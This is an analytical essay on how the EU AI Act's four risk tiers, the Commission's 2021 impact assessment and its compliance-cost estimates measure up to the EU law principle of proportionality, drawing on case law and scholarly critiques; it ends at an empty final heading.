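# Proportionality and the risk tiers of the EU AI Act

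## The proportionality principle and the four tiers proposed in 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" ones, requires simple disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. Officials call this a risk-based approach because the type and weight of the legal duties depend on the risk.

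The tiers also had a legal purpose. EU legislation must be proportionate, which means roughly that it may not burden anyone more than its aims require. The Commission relied on the tiers to argue that its proposal met this condition.

### What proportionality requires

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of EU action may not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties. Protocol No 2, an annex to the Treaties, requires those who draft laws to justify each draft with regard to proportionality. They must also take account of the need to keep any financial or administrative burden small and commensurate with the objective, whether it falls on the Union, national governments, local authorities, businesses or citizens.

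The test itself comes from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Its classic wording dates from *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, and it has three steps:

- **Suitability:** the measure must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim.
- **Necessity:** where several measures would achieve the aim, the legislature must take the least onerous.
- **Balance:** the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim, even if no gentler measure would work.

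Suppose a law aims to stop biased hiring software. A duty to print the vendor's address on the box would fail on suitability. A ban on all such software would fail on necessity if bias testing worked just as well. A testing duty so expensive that it put vendors out of business to prevent a few minor errors would fail on balance.

The Court applies the test leniently to legislation. When lawmakers must make political, economic and social choices and complex assessments, the judges ask only whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, not whether it is the best one available. The leading example is *Vodafone* (2010), in which four mobile operators challenged an EU regulation that capped the price of calls made abroad. They argued, among other things, that capping the price to customers was unnecessary because lawmakers could have capped only the wholesale price that one network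 charges another and let competition lower the retail price.

In *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised why the operators lost. The average retail charge was €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. Lawmakers could reasonably doubt that operators would pass on a wholesale cut, since few customers choose a network for its roaming prices. The caps were temporary, and the Commission had made "an exhaustive study of alternatives" before proposing them. The Court found it enough that the legislature had looked at the options and had good reasons for its choice, and did not work out for itself which cap was the lightest that would do the job.

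In a later case, seven member states challenged a package of road haulage rules, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld nearly all of it (*The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package*, 2024). The Court annulled only the requirement that lorries return to an operational centre in their home country every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council had not established that they had enough information to assess its proportionality when they adopted it. The evidence behind a law therefore matters legally. For the AI proposal, most of that evidence is in the impact assessment, the Commission staff document that compared the policy options.

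Article 5(4) protects those who bear the burden of a law, chiefly firms and states. EU law also uses proportionality to protect people from interference with their rights. Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. The two uses can lead to different results. For example, a permissive rule on police face recognition would cost suppliers almost nothing, so it would raise little concern under Article 5(4), but it could put a whole city under surveillance, which would need a strong justification under Article 52(1). The two uses also overlap, because the freedom to conduct a business is a Charter right (Article 16), so firms can invoke Article 52(1) too.

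### The tiers as the Commission drew them

The *Explanatory Memorandum* that opens the European Commission's 2021 proposal distinguishes three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and "low or minimal". The usual count of four tiers comes from splitting the last level into systems with a transparency duty and systems without one.

| Tier | Place in the proposal | Main duties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
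| Prohibited | Article 5 | No sale or use, with exceptions for some police use of biometric identification | Social scoring of citizens by a public authority |
| High-risk | Articles 6–51, Annexes II and III | Requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy; a conformity assessment before sale | Software that filters job applications |
| Subject to transparency duties | Article 52 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content | A customer-service chatbot |
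| Minimal-risk | Article 69 (voluntary codes of conduct) | None | A spam filter |

Article 5 prohibited four practices. Two involved manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of people such as children or persons with disabilities. The third was social scoring by public authorities that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. The fourth was "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as live face recognition on a shopping street. Police could still use it to search for specific victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority would have to find each use necessary and proportionate, normally in advance,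 and a member state could disallow such use entirely. This requirement uses proportionality in the Charter sense, to protect the people being scanned.

The high-risk tier carried most of the law's weight. Its duties fell mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Organisations that use such systems in their work (the proposal called them "users", the final Act "deployers") had lighter ones. Take a company that sells software for filtering job applications. It would have to:

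- run a risk management process through the whole life of the system (Article 9);
- check its training data for possible biases, and use data sets that are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before the sale and build in automatic logging (Articles 11 and 12);
- supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and its known limits (Article 13);
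- design the system so that a person can understand, override or stop it (Article 14);
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15).

The company would also need a quality management system, and before selling the product it would have to carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets all these requirements. It would then affix the CE mark and register the system in a public EU database. Some of these duties vary within the tier. Under Article 8, the system's intended purpose is considered in judging compliance, and under Article 9, testing need not go beyond what that purpose requires.

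Article 52 imposed the much lighter duty of disclosure. People would have to be told when they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious, and when a system was reading their emotions or categorising them by their biometric data. Anyone who used AI to make a convincing fake image, recording or video would have to disclose this. These duties could apply on top of the high-risk ones, so the tiers overlapped somewhat. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would fall under both sets of rules. The proposal imposed no new obligations on the remaining systems. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, puts video games, spam filters and most business analytics in this group, which makes up the vast majority of AI applications.

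### Two routes into the high-risk tier

A system could become high-risk through product safety law if it met two conditions in Article 6(1). The AI had to be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex II, or be such a product itself, and those laws had to require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex listed twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Software that steers a surgical device would qualify if the device needed outside certification, but not if the manufacturer could certify it alone. The AI requirements would be added to the product's existing assessment, so the manufacturer would face only one procedure. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships have their own approval regimes, and for them the AI requirements would only guide later legislation.

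The other route was Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. Any system intended for a listed use counted as high-risk. The proposal allowed the Commission to add uses within these areas if they posed at least as much risk as those already listed, but not to remove any.

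Most Annex III providers would carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The European Commission justified this on the grounds that regulation was at an early stage and too few people were able to audit AI. It described remote biometric identification as the exception that would need an outside assessor, but under Article 43(1), providers of these systems could also assess themselves if they had fully applied harmonised standards. These are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

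Both routes leave the sorting to the legislator. Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, contrast this with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, under which each organisation assesses the risks of its own data processing and chooses measures to match. They still see both laws as aiming for an "optimal" balance between preventing harm and avoiding over-regulation. A firm that assesses its own risks can correct a mismatch between its duties and the danger it poses. Under the 2021 text it could not, so proportionality depended on how well the Commission had drawn the lists.

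### The argument of section 2.3

The memorandum's section on proportionality is five sentences long. Each contributes a separate premise.

**Burdens fall only where high risk is likely.** This belongs to the necessity step, which requires that the law go no wider than the problem. It is true when the proposal is compared with a law that regulates all AI alike, which the Commission considered and rejected. Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, argues that avoiding such a law was the main point of the tiers. The proposal defined AI very broadly, covering machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods, so without tiers the duties would have applied to much harmless software. On this reading, the risk-based approach serves more to limit the law's scope than to manage risk.

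Mahler's reading seems right, and it shows that the premise is modest. The test of necessity is whether something lighter than the proposal, such as a shorter list or fewer duties, would have protected people equally well. Section 2.3 contains no such comparison. The memorandum's phrase "likely to pose high risks" is also weaker than the legal text, under which any listed use counts as high-risk. A simple statistical filter for job applications to a small firm is therefore in the same tier as software that screens candidates for a multinational.

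**Other systems face at most light transparency duties.** This premise also concerns necessity, and it touches on balance, since it imposes only a small burden where the risk is small. It is the easiest of the five premises to verify, because Article 52 contains little beyond duties to inform and does not apply to most systems.

The European Commission claimed that the high-risk requirements are strictly necessary and fill gaps in existing law. Strict necessity is more than the Court demands of a legislature, and the Commission gave little support for it. It listed the requirements together (data quality, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness) without explaining why any one of them is indispensable. The claim about gaps is easier to defend. For example, EU law already forbids discrimination in hiring, but a rejected applicant can seldom see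 how the software reached its result. A duty to examine the training data applies before anyone has been harmed.

This sentence is also the only place where section 2.3 addresses suitability by connecting the requirements to a reduction in risk, and it asserts that connection without supporting it. Elsewhere, the memorandum states that the requirements derive from ethics guidelines that more than 350 organisations had piloted, and that they were "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". This is decent evidence that firms can comply, but weaker evidence that compliance prevents harm.

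The 2021 proposal predicted that standards, guidance and compliance tools would keep costs down. If a provider can follow a ready-made standard, the same protection costs less, which helps the case for both necessity and balance. But the drafters allowed for the possibility that standards would be missing, since Article 43 contains a rule for that case.

**Costs are proportionate to the aims and to the benefits for operators.** The Commission covers the balance step in a single sentence, without the figures given in the impact assessment. It weighs the costs to operators against the objectives achieved and the "economic and reputational benefits" that operators can expect. Protocol No 2 also covers burdens on national authorities. The Commission estimated that supervision would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state, but it put this estimate in the memorandum's budget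 section and left it out of the weighing.

### The bans and the freedom to conduct a business

Section 2.3 does not mention the prohibitions, although a ban is the heaviest burden a law can place on a product. The justification for them is in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Recital 14, in the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, presents the bans as part of a "proportionate and effective" set of rules, but does not apply the proportionality test to them. Recital 15 gives the substantive reason, which is that the practices contradict Union values such as human dignity, equality and democracy. The recitals do weigh benefits against risks for police biometric identification, but in setting out the exceptions to the ban. Recital 19 allows these exceptions only where the use is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest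 that outweighs the risks.

Teichmann, writing about the final Act, reads the bans as a precaution against grave harm before it occurs, and finds proportionality in the graded duties of the other tiers. That describes the design well, but the bans must also be proportionate. Article 5(4) TEU applies to all EU action, and the Court worded its three-step test in *Fedesa* for a prohibition. For social scoring, the Commission could have argued that no safeguards would remove the harm, so nothing milder than a ban would be enough, but that argument does not appear in the memorandum's section on proportionality.

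In the memorandum's later section on fundamental rights, the European Commission acknowledged that the proposal restricts the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of art and science. It justified the restrictions by health, safety, consumer protection and the protection of other fundamental rights, and called them proportionate and "limited to the minimum necessary" to prevent serious safety risks and likely infringements of rights. This is the language of Article 52(1) of the Charter, applied on behalf of firms. But the passage refers to the development and use of high-risk AI, and the Commission gave no separate reasons there for the bans. It was more specific about trade secrets. Firms would disclose only the minimum that individuals need to seek a remedy and that authorities need for supervision, and officials who saw source code would be bound by confidentiality.

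## How the impact assessment chose the tiers

The memorandum's five sentences on proportionality are mostly conclusions. The reasoning is in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal. The assessment compares five options for regulating AI and explains how the Commission selected the high-risk uses.

### The five options

The officials compared each option with a baseline in which the EU passed no general AI law and industry kept writing its own ethical codes.

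Option 1 was a voluntary label. Any provider could apply for it, whatever its system's risk, by committing to the five requirements that the proposal sets for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight. The commitment would then bind the provider, and national authorities could suspend the label or impose fines. The weakness is that makers of the riskiest systems could choose not to apply.

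Under option 2, the EU would have dealt with problems one at a time, revising existing laws or passing new ones for uses such as recruitment software and deepfakes. The Commission conceded that such laws would probably protect people better in the cases they covered, because lawmakers could fit the duties to each use. But it expected the laws to come only after concerns had arisen and to be inconsistent with one another.

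Option 3 was a single law for all sectors that made the same five requirements mandatory, but only for high-risk systems. It also included the bans and the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes. Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for the remaining systems. Industry would write these codes without needing the Commission's approval, but falsely claiming to follow one would be an unfair commercial practice. Option 4 extended the mandatory requirements to every AI system.

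The Commission graded the options on four objectives, always in comparison with the baseline, and then on cost-effectiveness, coherence with other EU policy and proportionality. It found options 1 and 2 only partly coherent and the others fully so. The remaining verdicts were as follows:

| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Cost-effective | Proportionate |
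|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: voluntary label | No better | No better | No better | Partially better | Yes | Yes |
| 2: sector-by-sector rules | Partially better | Partially better | Partially better | Partially better | Yes | Yes |
| 3: mandatory rules for high-risk AI | Better | Better | Better | Better | Yes | Yes |
| 3+: the same plus voluntary codes | Better | Better | Better | Much better | Yes | Yes |
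| 4: mandatory rules for all AI | Much better | Better | Much better | Better | No | No |

### What proportionality decided

Section 7.5 of the impact assessment covers proportionality in about half a page. The European Commission found options 1, 2, 3 and 3+ proportionate. It rejected only option 4, which would burden every AI system whether or not its risks justified the burden, at a much higher total cost and with "no or only small additional benefits". Option 4 had already failed on cost-effectiveness for much the same reason.

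The Commission made the remaining choices based on effectiveness. The label and the sectoral laws were lighter than option 3 but would have left more people unprotected. Rejecting them is consistent with the necessity step of the legal test, which requires choosing a lighter measure only if it works as well. Option 3+, which added codes of conduct, scored higher than option 3 only on the single market, because the Commission expected the codes to increase trust in AI. It admitted that it did not know how many firms would follow them. The codes bind only those who sign up, so adding them could hardly make the law disproportionate, but it also doesn't show whether the mandatory part is proportionate.

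The case against option 4 is less clear-cut than the verdict suggests. The Commission graded it above option 3+ on safety and rights and on enforcement, but then wrote that its extra benefits were small or nil. It explained that most of the additional systems posed little risk, and that heavy duties could deter useful ones, such as software that detects bias. That is plausible, but a lighter version of option 3 would have been harder to reject than option 4, and section 2.3 of the memorandum does not include that comparison. The Commission did print a table of variants it had discarded within the options, but those that changed the requirements would all have added to the five (with environmental well-being, social responsibility, privacy and redress), and none had only four.

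In the 2020 consultation on the Commission's White Paper, an earlier policy document, 42.5% of respondents supported confining the duties to high-risk AI and 30.6% doubted this limit. SMEs favoured it by 51% to 21%, and a clear majority of large businesses agreed, as did academic and research institutions. Among civil society organisations, more opposed the limit than supported it, and some warned of loopholes for low-risk systems. Individual citizens made up 45% of the opponents. Support thus tended to be stronger among the firms that would bear the duties than among the people the duties were meant to protect. The Commission had not yet published its list of high-risk uses, so respondents were judging the limit in principle.

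### Fixed tiers on a continuous scale

While arguing for the codes of conduct, the European Commission conceded that risk forms "a continuous graduation from zero to extremely high". It thought the codes would be most useful for systems just below the high-risk threshold.

Any cutoff on a continuous scale separates cases that are nearly alike. If risk were scored from 0 to 100 with the cutoff at 60, a system at 59 would have at most a duty of disclosure, while a system at 61 would have all the high-risk duties, just like one at 95. Voluntary codes reduce this gap only when firms below the cutoff choose to follow them. Systems just above it can get lighter duties only through the wording of the requirements, which take a system's intended purpose into account. A middle tier with some of the mandatory requirements, perhaps documentation alone, would have made the gap smaller, but none of the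 five options had one.

Fixed tiers can still be lawful. Laws often use thresholds, and the Court of Justice gives lawmakers wide discretion in setting them. But the more the obligations differ between two tiers, the better the reasons need to be for putting a given use in one rather than the other.

### The selection of high-risk uses

For AI inside regulated products, the Commission borrowed the line that product safety law already drew. For stand-alone systems it needed a method of its own, and it set out ten criteria:

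- how widely people use the system, or are about to;
- whether it has already caused harm or given rise to significant concerns;
- how serious the harm is;
- whether the system can scale up and affect many people or whole groups;
- whether it may cause more than one kind of harm;
- how far people depend on the outcome, for example because they cannot opt out;
- how vulnerable they are in relation to the organisation using the system;
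- whether anyone can reverse the outcome;
- whether effective legal remedies are available;
- how far existing EU law already prevents or reduces the risk.

The criterion on existing law explains some of the gaps in the list. Parliament had named trading as a high-risk use, for instance, but the Commission left algorithmic trading out because financial regulation already covers it extensively. Parliament and the White Paper had proposed starting with whole sectors, such as health care and transport. The Commission considered sectors too broad, since software that manages documents in a court is low-risk even though justice is a sensitive field.

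The screening started from 132 use cases in a draft technical report by the International Organization for Standardization. The officials added uses that Parliament and respondents to the consultation had flagged, and some from other sources. They then applied the ten criteria, and the uses that remained became the proposed Annex III. The main text gives no weights or pass mark for the criteria and refers readers to an annex for how they were applied. A catalogue of use cases is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show where AI has harmed people.

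The European Commission admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm was scarce, because data and monitoring were lacking. Elsewhere in the document, though, it cited reports that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool biased against women, that US authorities were investigating the Apple credit card after complaints of sex discrimination, and that journalists had analysed COMPAS, software used in American courts to predict reoffending. Recruitment, credit scoring and the prediction of reoffending all ended up in Annex III. Cases like these show that a harm is real, but not how common it is in Europe or elsewhere.

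The Commission was not entirely consistent about evidence either. It left out brokering, taxation and emission controls partly because there was too little evidence that AI had caused harm there. It also thought existing law covered these uses, so leaving them out may well have been right. But it did not require representative evidence for the uses it included.

### Two rejected alternatives

The Commission could have written only general criteria into the law and left each provider to assess whether its own system was high-risk. It acknowledged that this approach might be more dynamic and catch dangerous uses that its own screening had missed. It rejected the approach because firms would be legally uncertain whether the law applied to them and would face higher costs to find out.

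A stronger reason against self-assessment is that providers gain from rating their own systems as low-risk and can choose a method that produces a low rating. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. For example, if a provider estimates the probability of harm purely from past observations, a harm that nobody has recorded gets a probability of zero. The provider could then lower its estimated risk by collecting less data. The 2024 Act nevertheless brought back a limited form of self-assessment in the Article 6(3) exemption.

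The other alternative was to require a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights. Canada and the United States already had similar assessments, and the Council of Europe and the EU's own Fundamental Rights Agency recommended them. The European Commission considered the requirement unnecessary because organisations using high-risk AI would "normally" have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway, which "could be interpreted broadly" to cover other rights.

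Avoiding duplicate duties is a proper necessity argument, but this one depends on organisations interpreting "data protection" broadly. An employer that reads the term literally may check how its hiring software stores applicants' data and never ask whether the software treats older applicants fairly. Parliament and the Council added a version of the duty to the final Act.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's first opinion

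An earlier draft of the impact assessment had failed the Commission's own quality control. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board discussed it on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion, which appears in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). Besides objecting to the treatment of costs and of liability law, the Board found that the draft dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and too little with their content. It asked for:

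- a firm justification of the basis for selecting the four prohibited practices;
- a clear definition of high-risk systems and reasons for the list, and likewise for the obligations;
- an explanation of how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly adapting;
- alternatives to the chosen bans, list and obligations;
- an account of how a changing list could be compatible with legal certainty.

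These are close to the questions a court would ask about necessity. The Board approved a revised draft in 2021 but still had doubts about the cost figures.

The published document responds best to the request for alternatives. For most choices, it names the variants the Commission discarded and gives reasons, though some are thin. It also explains that any amendment to the list would need evidence, an impact assessment and a consultation, and that firms would get time to adapt. The Commission accepted that legal certainty "would nevertheless not be absolute".

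The impact assessment only partly explains how the bans were chosen. The European Commission argued that manipulative AI undermines personal autonomy, and that social scoring by public authorities conflicts with equality and dignity. It cited recommendations by the Council of Europe and UNICEF on manipulation, and a call from more than 60 campaign groups to prohibit social scoring. For remote biometric identification, it rejected both a complete ban, which would have blocked searches for terrorists, and having no special limits, which would have left room for abuse. It did not ban the micro-targeting of voters and consumers because the planned Digital Services Act would deal with it. Nor did it ban predictive policing or the use of AI to allocate social security, because it considered that these could be beneficial with the right safeguards.

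These reasons are real, but they do not provide a test for when a high risk becomes unacceptable. The ten criteria apply to the high-risk list, and the main text has no equivalent for the bans. Predictive policing shows the difficulty, since it also affects equality and dignity, and the campaign groups wanted it banned too.

The impact assessment gives its weakest answer to the Board's question about reliable identification. The ten criteria set out what an assessor should look at, but they do not show that two assessors would reach the same result, and the admitted scarcity of evidence makes such agreement harder to assume.

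### Do the tiers measure risk?

Several scholars have argued that the tiers are not really the product of risk assessment. Mahler regards the risk levels as legal thresholds rather than measurements. On this view, "high risk" marks the point at which the legislator considers mandatory duties justified. This fits how the Commission worked and makes the lack of a score defensible. But if "high-risk" means roughly "deserving of these duties", then limiting the duties to high-risk systems cannot show that they are proportionate.

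Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, criticise the EU for relying so little on empirical knowledge when it defined risk. The Commission's admission about evidence supports them. In the Commission's defence, nobody had been collecting the data systematically, and its proposal would oblige providers to report serious incidents. Waiting for proof would have left people exposed. The Court of Justice also asks whether lawmakers had enough information to judge proportionality, which requires less than a statistical record of harm. But a list that starts from concerns should change as evidence emerges, and the 2021 text let the Commission add uses but not remove them.

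Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. Among other things, he objects to its closed categories and to the absence of a risk-benefit analysis. None of the ten criteria covers a system's benefits, which supports his second objection. A credit-scoring model that opens up loans to people whom banks used to refuse is in the same tier as one that shuts them out. The Commission did consider benefits when deciding whether a use was prohibited or high-risk, as when it declined to ban predictive policing, but they had no comparable role in deciding whether a use was high-risk or free of duties.

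Gasiola and colleagues read the final Act more favourably. On their reading, lawmakers balance twice, first weighing the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the system, and then the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. A system belongs in the lowest tier that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, which would make the tiers proportionate almost by design.

The difficulty is in the word "risk". The 2024 Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and each part of that definition is open to interpretation:

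- **Probability** depends on the event one counts. If a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone in any one conversation, harm looks unlikely. Over 100,000 independent conversations, at least one case of harm is almost certain.
- **Severity** has no common unit. A court can put a price on damaged property, but hardly on a loss of free expression. The most one can usually do is rank harms as more or less serious.
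- **Combination** may mean multiplying the two and adding up the results for all possible harms, which gives the expected risk. Or it may mean looking at severity first and considering probability only for harms that are serious enough.

The way a regulator combines probability and severity can change which system looks riskier. A system with a 0.1% chance of a harm rated 100 has an expected risk of 0.1, and one with a 50% chance of a harm rated 1 has an expected risk of 0.5. By that measure, the second looks five times as risky. A regulator who starts with severity would worry about the first and might never examine the second.

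Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implicitly takes the approach that puts severity first. It bans live biometric identification by police, subject to exceptions, regardless of how probable harm is in a given case. The ten criteria of 2021 support this reading, since most of them concern how bad a harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether they could escape or undo it. This is a persuasive interpretation of the Act but a weaker defence of how the list came about, because it reconstructs a logic from the finished text. Their paper also finds no specific method for calculating risk anywhere from the impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines.

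### Legal certainty as a defence

The best reply to these critics is that a fixed list is easy to use. A perfectly calibrated law would require a separate examination of each system, and every provider would have to pay for one before knowing whether it had any duties. With a list, a company selling recruitment software can look up its product. The Commission claimed that under option 3 firms "would know exactly" which applications counted as high-risk. If so, putting some systems in the wrong tier may be acceptable, and the list may even be the less burdensome choice overall.

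The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) say it is "not feasible" to list exhaustively the AI systems that may be high-risk under the product route, because the systems and products are so diverse. That route always depended on other laws, so this does not discredit the list of stand-alone uses, but it does show that the word "exactly" was too strong.

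The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess its risks systematically. This supports the decision not to leave classification to providers. But the agency warned that the Act could create loopholes without further guidance on which systems count as high-risk, so the list had not yet provided the certainty that was supposed to justify it.

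## Compliance costs and relief for small firms

In the memorandum's section on proportionality, the Commission called the costs of its proposal proportionate but gave no figures. In its impact assessment, it estimated that suppliers of high-risk systems would spend €100 million to €500 million on meeting the requirements in 2025. The accuracy of that estimate matters for the balance step of the proportionality test, especially for small firms, which have less income to cover a fixed cost.

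### How the Commission built the estimate

The cost data came from a study that the Commission had ordered from outside consultants. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating regulatory burdens. It involves listing the tasks a legal duty creates, estimating the hours each one takes, multiplying by an hourly wage and adding the cost of any purchases. For the requirement on training data, for example, they estimated about 86 hours of work at €32 an hour, or €2,763.

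The European Commission went from costs like this one to a total for the EU in five steps:

1. It added up three costs for the supplier of an average system: €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and traceability, and €3,627 for providing information. The sum is €10,780, which it rounded to €10,000.
2. It removed about a third, because firms would do some of this work anyway. That left €6,000–7,000 per system by 2025.
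3. It assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, and put the compliance cost at roughly 4–5% of that. (Even €7,000 is only 4.1%.)
4. It applied this percentage to the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion. If the law covered all AI, the cost would be about €3 billion.
5. It guessed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, which brought the total down to €100–500 million.

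At €170,000 each, €65 billion buys about 380,000 systems, so the Commission was expecting roughly 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk ones.

The assumed share of AI systems that would be high-risk is the least supported part of the cost estimates. The Commission wrote that it could not estimate the costs precisely because the legislator had not yet decided on the list of high-risk uses. It chose 5–15%, reasoning that high-risk status would be exceptional. Renda and colleagues used 10% and wrote that the actual proportion was "unknown".

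The reduction of a third also depends heavily on the supporting study's assumption that firms in most sectors would rapidly become better at handling data between 2022 and 2025. If they stayed at their 2020 level, the reduction would be only 9%, and the cost would be about €9,800 per system. The cost estimate uses a wage of €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop the consultants held in October 2020 considered too low for AI specialists. Nearly all of the €10,780 is staff time, so doubling the wage would roughly double the cost.

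Some of the Commission's choices have the opposite effect. It used the highest investment forecast, and the lowest would have halved the total. It also expected makers of high-risk systems to take more precautions than average even without a law, because they face a sceptical public.

### Costs outside the total

The Commission's total covers only three of the proposal's five requirements. Renda and colleagues also counted €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight, which brought the cost of an average system to €29,277. Subtracting the cost of normal business practice left €18,629, nearly three times the Commission's figure.

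The Commission left human oversight out of the supplier's compliance costs because the user pays for it. It estimated oversight separately at €5,000–8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time job. Separating the two is reasonable, but an employer that used a hiring system for five years would spend €25,000–40,000 on oversight, several times what the supplier spends on compliance. Protocol No 2 covers burdens on all businesses, so the proportionality assessment should include this cost too.

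The Commission left the cost of the accuracy and robustness requirement out of its total, reasoning that a supplier has to make its product work anyway. When a Commission spokesperson repeated this argument to Tech Monitor, the analyst Benjamin Mueller replied that it would undermine the need for the law. The spokesperson answered that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on the goodwill of companies. Both had a point, because the requirement protects people only from firms that would otherwise neglect accuracy, and those firms would have to pay the €10,733. The Commission counted on the benefit of changing their behaviour but did not include the cost.

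The Commission estimated the cost of verification separately. Where a system needed outside assessment, it expected the assessing body to charge €3,000–7,500 to review the documents, plus €1,000–2,000 a day to audit the firm's quality management system. It put the total cost of verification at around €100 million. Renda and colleagues estimated about €727 million in 2025 because they assumed that every high-risk system would need outside assessment. The Commission's figure fits the proposal better, since the proposal let most Annex III providers assess their own systems.

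The most serious omission is the cost of setting up a quality management system, meaning the written procedures, responsibilities and records a firm uses to control how it designs, tests and updates its products. Every provider of a high-risk AI system would need one. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000–330,050 to set one up and get its first product assessed, and then €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said that including the cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had a quality management system. Medical device makers may already have had one, but the Commission's own consultants had warned that SMEs were less likely to and that the upfront cost could keep them out of the market.

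### The Board's second opinion

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's first opinion was negative and criticised the treatment of costs. Its second opinion, in March 2021, was positive, but the Board still found that the draft "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and did not name their sources. This uncertainty about costs made it hard to judge whether the fixed costs would keep out SMEs and new firms. The Board told the Commission to explain where and why its figures differed from the supporting study. The published assessment explains how it treats accuracy and human oversight but still omits the cost of setting up a quality management system.

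The European Commission also gave the Board a table of costs, in euros, and benefits. The table describes fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, and more beneficial applications, as "not quantifiable". Greater trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI are "not directly quantifiable", meaning they could in theory be calculated with far more data.

The Court of Justice does not require lawmakers to put a monetary value on rights, so the lack of one is not in itself a legal defect. The memorandum's claim about balance was therefore a judgement rather than a calculation. The Commission could have made that judgement easier to check by working out how much good each system's compliance would have to do to justify its cost. For example, if a supplier spends €7,000 on compliance for a hiring system that screens 20,000 applicants, the cost is 35 cents per applicant, and readers can judge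 whether checking for bias is worth that much.

### The €31 billion figure

The best-known criticism of the estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the Act's cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

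CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suspected that Mueller had taken the study's highest compliance cost, 17% of a system's value, and applied it to all AI investment. The figures are consistent with this, since the study's high forecasts for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But most AI would not be high-risk, and few firms start with no compliance measures in place. The study's own yearly figures, which assume a 10% high-risk share and subtract the cost of normal practice, add up to about €2.4 billion over the five years. CEPS was clearly right on this point, but the larger number persisted in political debate. It was still in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites research from 2025.

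Mueller's estimate for individual firms holds up better than his total for the whole economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put a typical SME's costs for a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS thought he had added the maximum set-up cost of €330,000 to the yearly cost of €71,400. It objected that a firm pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system, and that later products cost less. But it accepted that these were "indeed relevant costs, especially for SMEs". The estimate is therefore a worst case for a first product rather than a typical cost, but it covers a real duty that the Commission had left out.

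### How many systems are high-risk?

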